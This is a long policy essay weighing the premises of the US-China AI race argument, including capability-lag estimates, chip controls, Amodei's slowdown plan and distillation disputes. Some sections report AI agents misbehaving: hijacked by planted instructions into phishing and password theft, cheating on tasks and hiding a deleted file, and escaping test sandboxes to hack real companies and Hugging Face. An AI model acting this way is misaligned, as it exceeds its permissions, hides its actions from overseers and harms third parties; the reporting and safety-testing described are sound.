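Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The example below converts Kimi K3's score on it into a lag, using scores from Epoch's data of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Country | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | February 5, 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | March 5, 2026 | 158.6 |
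| Kimi K3 | China | July 16, 2026 | 157.3 |

K3's score lies between the two American scores, so the United States passed K3's level between February 5 and March 5. Those dates are 161 and 133 days before K3's announcement, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. If progress was steady between the two American releases, the United States reached K3's level around February 18, and the lag is 4.9 months.

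A trend line gives nearly the same answer. The best American scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the fitted line reaches 157.3 around February 10, about 5.1 months before K3. But Epoch's 90% interval for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and on the same trend line those scores correspond to lags of about seven and three months, respectively.

The measured lag also depends on the date. Epoch counts two models as equal if their scores are within a point of each other, which gives a lag of 4.4 months on the day K3 came out. No Chinese model had beaten K3's score by September 1, so by then the same rule gave 5.9 months. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. Two careful analysts can therefore disagree by more than a month just because one wrote before a release and the other after.

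By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. In May 2026 Epoch reported that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind closed ones since January. That figure is a fair guide to China's lag, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. However, open-weight models were an average of eight points behind, and the frontier, which gains 14 points a year, takes about seven months to gain that much.

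All these figures measure how long ago American models were at the level Chinese models have reached now. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know when Chinese models will reach the current American level. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expected Chinese models to match it around March 2027, a lag of 11 months with a likely range of roughly 9 to 14. This is longer than the lag measured backward because American scores on Epoch's index were rising faster than Chinese ones.

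### Why the latest figures conflict

| Date (2026) | Measure | How far China is behind |
|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford AI Index, user votes | 2.7% |
| April | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| July | Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July | Epoch index, Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% |
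| Late November | Tom's Hardware analysis | Up to 9 months |
| Early December | Revised Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 28% |

The two July figures both describe K3 in the same week. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave 58% of the weight in its index to short programming tasks and work as an agent, where K3 was strong. Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is. K3 did poorly on Epoch's difficult mathematics problems, scoring below an American model seven months older.

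In late October Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private tests. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur writing on the news site iFeng, reports that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell from fourth in the world on the old index to twelfth on the new one, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. Qi thinks the change was reasonable, because the new tests are closer to what people now want models to do.

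New American releases also account for some of the change. Kimi K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September, before the revision, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The nine-month figure comes from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (2026), a Tom's Hardware analysis. Ahmed, its author, warns that Chinese models "may fall behind" by up to nine months because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things. Nine months is therefore the upper end of a forecast, which would be consistent with an average lag of five or six months. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 3 to 12 months.

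The lag also differs by subject, and even within one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two leading Chinese models were four and five months behind on narrow hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025. The gap was much larger on longer tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3 also failed in all 41 attempts to write an attack that would let an intruder run any program on the target, while the best models succeeded in about half.

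The larger estimates of the gap are the better guide if military power or faster AI research depends on long, difficult tasks, but the smaller ones are more useful for judging whether customers will switch to a cheaper Chinese product.

### Models nobody outside can test

Every figure above compares models that outsiders could test. American companies have stronger models they haven't released, and they may hold a model back for months. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A comparable model, Claude Fable 5, reached the public on June 9. When a Chinese model reaches that level, its lag will be three and a half months longer if analysts count from February 24 instead of June 9.

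Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety testing, which would mean they release models sooner after finishing them. If so, comparing release dates understates the American lead, perhaps by a month.

### What the chip controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The gap between American and Chinese AI has since shrunk from years to months, though it might have shrunk faster without the controls. Chinese companies adapted by getting more out of fewer chips and, as DW describes it, by building open models on "good enough" technology.

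The shortage still slows them down. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that the country had built a lot of computing capacity but could not yet use all of it smoothly. Chinese chips run on several different software systems, so developers have to keep adapting their models.

Washington has also loosened the controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American officials can't treat the rival's finishing time (*R* in the earlier formula) as fixed, because their decisions affect it. If they allow chip sales to China and then cite the narrow gap as a reason to hurry, their own policy is partly responsible for that gap.

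For models like those on sale in 2026, the timing premise is roughly true. Chinese models probably match what American models could do four to nine months earlier, and China will probably need somewhat longer than that to match the current American ones. The United States could spend a few months on precautions and stay ahead, but it doesn't have the lead of a few years that Amodei hoped for. This conclusion assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast if the Americans slowed down, which is doubtful because some of their progress comes from distillation and other ways of learning from the leaders.

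### Committed to what?

A small gap between Chinese and American AI shows that China can build advanced AI, but not what it wants to build. The commitment premise also doesn't require a race. It would be true if China would build superintelligence for its own reasons, even without caring whether it finished before the United States.

The clearest statements of ambition come from companies. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in a speech that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba sells computing, so Wu gains if customers expect to need a lot of it. But American companies also use predictions about AI to sell their products, and they are still building the systems they talk about.

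The Chinese state also supports the industry. Top leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese state policy and capital were behind the spread of open-weight models, and the committee considers this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. This is stronger evidence of a contest for markets and influence than of a race to superintelligence, because a country that expected a decisive advantage from its best models would be unlikely to let its rival download them. But a country that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models, and might stop once it took the lead.

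Some Chinese security measures look more like those of a country in a race. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. Other press reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such restrictions could protect a strategic project, but they could also protect trade secrets or keep American companies from hiring the staff.

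### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall and two colleagues, October 2026) quotes this and largely agrees. It points out that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which has inside knowledge and an interest in competitive policies. The Air Force was in a similar position during the missile gap.

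The source of a claim does not settle whether it is true. The Air Force exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles, but the Soviet Union did want a large missile force. China's own conduct is better evidence of whether it is racing. Rendall and colleagues observe that China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither it nor the United States has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. But they also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

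Chinese policy focuses on putting AI to use. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and businesses should adopt AI, not for building a superhuman system. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese officials again spoke of AI helping every industry. Chow describes China's strategy as "fast following", which means learning from the leader's advances and catching up quickly.

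A fast follower will probably build whatever the leader builds, soon afterward, but it has not shown that it would go first. The evidence supports the commitment premise for models a little better than today's, because Chinese companies already have the people, money and customers. It does not yet support the claim that the Chinese state would pursue superintelligence whatever the United States did.

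Beijing may not have decided whether to race. American progress could push it toward a decision, as the bombing of Hiroshima pushed Moscow. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find security flaws and turn them into weapons. A government that fears American models for this reason may want rules to limit them, or it may want similar models of its own.

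### The talks of September and November 2026

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump held two summits that autumn. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterward of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

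None of these announcements limits how fast either country trains its models or how powerful the models can become. An incident channel may stop an accident from turning into a crisis, and regular meetings let each side ask what the other is doing. But the promise about military decisions exists only in one official's account, and neither side can enforce it.

A country can also negotiate while it races. Stalin let his diplomats negotiate over the Baruch Plan while his crash program to build an atomic bomb went ahead. Willingness to meet is therefore weak evidence of what either China or the United States plans to do.

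### Signs that commitment had changed

A sign that China is racing is useful to American officials only if it is much more likely when China is racing than when it is not. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China is racing to superintelligence, then learns of new travel limits on researchers. If such limits are 80% likely in a race and 40% likely without one, the official's estimate should rise to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%, which is enough to justify investigating further but not starting a crash program.

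Some signs would be stronger:

- The leading Chinese companies stop publishing both their best models and their research, as American physicists did in 1940.
- The state takes chips and researchers from competing companies and puts them into one project.
- Spending on training grows far beyond anything the companies could earn from customers.
- Chinese models begin to appear ahead of American ones in abilities that nobody has demonstrated before.

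Each of these could still have another cause. For instance, companies might stop publishing because open models don't make money. But commercial motives probably wouldn't explain all four at once, and rival laboratories would find it hard to hide a merger from their employees, customers and suppliers.

Chip purchases are also evidence of the Chinese government's priorities. A government that cared only about speed would let its companies buy every foreign chip they could get, while one that put self-reliance first would push them toward slower Chinese chips and accept the delay.

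Evidence of restraint should also involve some sacrifice by China, which a speech about human control does not. If China made its companies hold back finished models until they passed safety tests, those companies would lose customers. If it let foreign inspectors into large data centers, it would expose secrets. Either step would give American officials good reason to lower their estimate of China's commitment to racing.

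## Whether AI built first by a rival would be worse

Even if China is committed to building advanced AI and is only months behind, the United States has no reason to hurry unless a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. People may fear that China would use an AI that works as intended for worse ends, such as repression or conquest, or that Chinese developers would build a less safe AI, one that criminals could misuse more easily or that its makers could not control.

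*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes both claims in one passage, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticizes. Amodei warns that Chinese projects will run risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid losing control, China could then dominate the democracies militarily.

The two claims affect the earlier loss calculation differently. Suppose an AI that escapes control causes a loss of 100, whoever built it. If its makers keep control, an American AI causes a loss of 2 and a Chinese one a loss of 20, because the two governments would use it differently. If the Americans have a 10% chance of losing control, *Lm* is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. The last column shows the probability of China building above which the United States does better to build, assuming as before that the United States has a 0.8 chance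 of being first.

| Case | Americans lose control | Chinese lose control | *Lm* | *Lr* | Build if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally careful, low risk | 10% | 10% | 11.8 | 28 | 54% |
| Equally careful, high risk | 50% | 50% | 51 | 60 | 88% |
| China less careful | 10% | 20% | 11.8 | 36 | 46% |
| Americans hurry, China does not | 30% | 10% | 31.4 | 28 | Never |

A government's aims matter only if it keeps control of its AI. The more likely both sides are to lose control, the less it matters which of them builds first. If losing control were the only danger, the only difference that mattered between builders would be how carefully they built. A country that would otherwise be more careful than its rival can lose that advantage by hurrying, as the last row shows.

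People also disagree about how much careful developers can reduce the risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the chance of disaster depends on how developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, and he rejects the idea that the chance is fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If even careful developers would probably lose control, the second row is the best guide, and the worse-version premise gives little support for building first.

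### Anthropic's case for an American lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading around the world.

Most of the paper is about the worse purposes a rival might use AI for. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by needing people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic expects AI to remove that limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and other surveillance on a huge scale. It also argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could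 have used it to break into American infrastructure.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese AI is less safe. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It adds that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to skip precautions and would make governments reluctant to regulate. But that is an objection to any close race, since two American companies a month apart would face the same temptation.

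Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from the policies it recommends, so its evidence deserves a closer look.

The claim that a rival would use AI for worse ends is plausible but hard to test. The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* tentatively expects fairly high average welfare in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. It still thinks such a future would miss most of the possible value, because much recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, minorities and animals, seems to have begun in the West. *China won't win the AI race* asks whether the world would be less authoritarian if another power gained the same overwhelming advantage. Elections and courts are a good reason to think it would be. But as Katzke and Futerman warned, the few people in charge of such a powerful AI system might be able to ignore both.

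### What the jailbreak test measured

Anthropic cites a September 2025 finding by CAISI that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the evaluation covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

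In another test, CAISI planted hidden instructions to make AI agents abandon their user's task and do something harmful. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as the American agents were. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

Both tests measure how easily an outsider can misuse a model. The difference they found is a real difference in safety, but it is little evidence of whether the makers would lose control of a much more capable system, because a model that refuses to help any criminal might still pursue aims of its own.

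The difference may also be shrinking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that a Beijing company released in June. CAISI wrote 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking and, for each model, counted the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that had no openly malicious purpose but involved building working attacks, and it answered sensitive questions about biology much more often than American models did.

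This comparison was somewhat uneven because CAISI tested the closed American models with the extra filters that ordinary users face, but ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which left out any filters in the company's service. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals. For misuse, the decision to publish a model's weights may therefore matter more than how well the developer trained it to refuse.

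### Jeffrey Ding's reply

About two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven of the Anthropic paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI.

One assumption is that a government could field a new military ability within weeks. Ding has studied more than ten technologies with uses throughout the economy, such as electricity, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would put AI to use faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a lead of a few months in models would give neither country much military power. This objection applies to both the usable-lead condition and the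 worse-version premise.

Ding also sees more than two possible futures. China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet spread without making every country democratic. He doesn't see American and Chinese AI as two separate national systems either. For example, Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

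In a footnote, Ding doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. But the sentence he quotes from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues is about the number of competing teams, not the size of the lead. In that model, a larger lead makes the leader more careful when the teams know one another's capabilities. A better reason for doubt is that nothing forces real companies to use a lead to take precautions, and they may use it to make money instead. Ding also points out that tighter chip controls would damage the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

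One reader objected that Ding barely considers AI that speeds up its own development. Ding mentions the possibility but responds by citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up its mistakes. That is weak evidence against rapid progress. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

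The objection is strongest for abilities that don't have to spread far before they matter. An army has to retrain soldiers and replace equipment, but a company can put a better model to work on research at once. Software security can also change quickly. Anthropic reports that with Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Ding's history is therefore a better guide to factories and armies than to hacking or AI research.

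### Differences among American developers

If American AI is safer because American developers are more careful, their systems should all do fairly well on safety tests. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results showing large differences among them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal 2026) describes 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. In one, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

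| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, as were open models from the American company Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than any of them. Google's two models differ more from each other than its better one does from OpenAI's, so even the company that built a model is a poor guide to how it behaves.

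These results weaken the premise as a claim about countries but support it as a claim about companies. If the most careful American developer stopped, a much less careful American one might take the lead. Cheating on office tasks differs from escaping human control, but the same InternetUA report mentions an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

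OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best scores, also had serious failures in 2026. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both companies got onto the internet from supposedly secure test environments and hacked real companies. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a test. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a British evaluation in which agents built on both companies' models took unauthorized actions online.

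These incidents can't show which country is more careful, because Chinese developers might have had similar ones without disclosing them. But the claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" such risks is hard to accept when Amodei describes the Hugging Face attack at length in his essay and admits to milder incidents at Anthropic.

### The call to slow down

That attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for asking the industry to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An extra year or two before models become that dangerous would, he thinks, let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan, which slows development without stopping it, has three steps:

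1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Some of this would need government help, because the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to check that everyone complies.

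*'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea the same day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, opposed slowing down, and neither the US nor the Chinese government backed the idea.

Amodei still relies on the worse-version premise, and wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Bauschard reports that Amodei would therefore let the democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over China. The usable-lead condition is thus central to his plan, because the lead gives the democracies time to take precautions.

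Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who was posting that week about the importance of winning. The criticism in the title depends on the commitment and timing premises, since a slowdown helps China only if China keeps going and is close enough to benefit. Amodei's limit is meant to prevent that, but it works only if officials know how long the lead is. If they believe the lead is nine months and slow down by eight, but it is actually five, the United States ends up three months behind.

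Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean for China to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, drones and engineers. He also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape its makers' control and then assume that a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state.

One response from China used the same argument with Anthropic as the rival. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that spread widely. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu expects AI to match his programming skills within a year, but reasons that if he slowed his company's work, others would build the same models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He wants everyone to have cheap, open access to the best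 AI, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Liu was speaking for himself, but his post shows that the commitment and worse-version premises can persuade people on both sides.

Although the Chinese government agreed to the September dialogue on AI, it is unlikely to accept a slowdown that preserves the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. Salib therefore thinks American policy can change China's commitment, and denies that building first is the best option.

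### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei wants an extra year or two, which is longer than the current US lead over China of about four to nine months. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to gain from tighter controls would be enough, but the United States would have to use all of it and would no longer be ahead of China.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that months are the wrong measure of the US lead over China. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power will provide extra researchers and faster experiments, so a country with much more of it could slow down and then speed up again. In Parrack's view, China could not keep up even if it briefly drew level, so the argument relies on the timing premise being false in the long run.

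Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies split the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 units to China's one, and that lead would shrink further if the chip controls failed.

Ordinary safety rules would reduce this advantage very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would set the United States back perhaps 1% to 2% in the race. A deliberate slowdown of several months would set it back much more, so this estimate supports testing and inspection but doesn't settle whether the country could follow Amodei's plan and stay ahead.

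A long lead has dangers too. It could frighten a rival into attacking, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American work. Chinese officials could see a two-year American lead as time to take such steps, even if American officials see it as time for precautions.

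## How much one AI developer changes the timing

Companies use the argument about each other as well as about China. Amodei writes that others would build AI "nearly as fast" if one company did not. Testing that claim means estimating how many months later the world would reach a given capability if one leading developer stopped.

### Who fills the empty place

The simplest answer is that if one developer stopped, the timing wouldn't change, because the next in line would take over. Career advisers have long debated this idea as "replaceability". *The replaceability effect*, an early post by the British career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses the example of banking. So many people want the top jobs that somebody else will take any job you refuse, and what matters is the difference between you and that person.

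*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) describes a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If whoever would otherwise have had the job would have saved nine, the worker makes a difference of only one life a week. The same reasoning applies to harm, so an engineer who joins a petrochemical company adds nothing to its emissions if another engineer in the job would have caused as much.

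MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis but deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. A safety-minded AI company makes a similar defense when it says it does less harm than whoever would take its place. MacAskill doesn't extend the defense to hired killers, and he admits in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complicated than in his charity worker example.

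Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, notes that when someone turns down a job, the person hired instead leaves another job open, and somebody may leave a third job to fill that one. Todd calls this the iteration effect and argues for adding up the consequences of every step. Suppose an engineer at a bank turns down an offer from an AI developer. The developer hires someone from a competitor instead, and the competitor hires someone from a university. AI development then has as many people as if the engineer had accepted. But if the competitor can't find anyone suitable, AI development has one person fewer.

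80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses supply and demand to explain why one more person looking for work in a field adds, on average, somewhere between zero and one job. The newcomer lowers pay very slightly, so employers create some extra jobs and some other workers leave for other fields. If employers create two jobs for every three workers who leave, each newcomer adds 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4 of a job. The figure is close to zero where licenses cap the number of jobs, and close to one in very specialized work where employers struggle to find anyone.

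In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd apologized for sometimes presenting the simple view. He wrote that even if half the harm would have happened anyway, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". Top AI researchers are probably closer to the specialized case than to banking, so Glover's scientist, who was certain to be replaced, may be a poor model for them.

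When a company stops, its rivals also replace it only partly. They can win its customers and hire its staff, but they lose whatever they were learning from it.

### From a gap to a delay

Suppose developer A would reach some capability in month 12, B in month 14 and C in month 15. If A stops and the others keep to their schedules, the capability arrives two months later, when B reaches it.

But B's plan to finish in month 14 may depend on A. Suppose B and C each save three months by learning from A's releases. Without A, B would need until month 17. If A's chips and staff then became available and saved B a month, B would finish in month 16.

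| What the estimate includes | B arrives in month | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the gap between A and B | 14 | 2 months |
| The loss of A's releases | 17 | 5 months |
| A's freed chips and staff as well | 16 | 4 months |

C would finish in month 18, or a little earlier if it also got some of A's chips. But if C had been working independently and learned nothing from A, it would still finish in month 15. The delay would then be three months at most, because it lasts only until the fastest remaining developer finishes.

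The timing also depends on which developer stops. If B stops, A still finishes in month 12, or slightly sooner if it gets B's chips, unless A had been hurrying because of B. If A stops releasing models but keeps developing them, it would still have the capability internally in month 12, while B, without A's releases or chips, would need until month 17.

### How close the second developer is

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top spot has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, and that models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

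The seven-week figure is for individual models, and a company can overtake its own model. To show the gap between companies, the table lists each of OpenAI's leading models with the first model from another company that scored within a point of it, using Epoch's scores from mid-2026.

| OpenAI model | Release | First match by a rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 8 weeks |
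| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 7 weeks |

So the two-month gap in the example is realistic. These figures are rough, because the uncertainty in each score is several points wide and release dates don't show when a company first had a model working. They also come from a period when OpenAI kept releasing models that Anthropic could study, so they measure only the simple delay, and the full delay could be longer.

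### What others learn from a leader

Google released an experimental model about three months after OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1. The newsletter Understanding AI judged Google's model not quite as good as o1.

That looks fast enough to suggest copying, but the others may already have been working on similar models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* notes that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so o1 may have saved its rivals only a little time. Nobody outside the companies knows when the rivals would have finished without it.

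A follower's release can also speed up other developers. After DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly formed special teams to study and imitate it, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares copying an AI advance to running a four-minute mile, which more runners managed once one had shown it was possible. Its other example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. But copying takes time even when the method is known, because a company has to start a new training run that may last three months. Some Chinese developers still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they can't simply copy what others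 have found.

### The distillation dispute

American developers say that Chinese companies also learn from their models more directly, by distilling them. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later accused Alibaba as well. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by a Washington think tank, collects the figures from Anthropic's February and June disclosures:

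| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September. SCSP notes that the counts in its own report are unverified and that benchmark scores can't show how much of Chinese companies' progress came from distillation.

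Three American security agencies went further that month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and says it significantly shortens development, but does not say by how many months.

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but some of the dates conflict. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out a month after R1's first release, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. DeepSeek could have used some of these models for later versions, but not to catch up with o1 in January 2025.

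The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5's release. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* says that Fable 5 therefore probably had no effect on K3.

Lambert, who writes about open models, explains that companies mostly use a stronger model's answers to start off a new model's reasoning, collecting perhaps a million examples for it to imitate. They then train the new model for a long time by trial and error, and as they do more of this training, the examples contribute less to the result. The strongest model's answers are often not the best ones to train on.

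In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) agrees that distillation helps but doubts that losing it would hold Chinese developers back much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent start-ups more than large technology companies.

Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can let a follower use several times less computing power. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data. Olmo 3 also relied on other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

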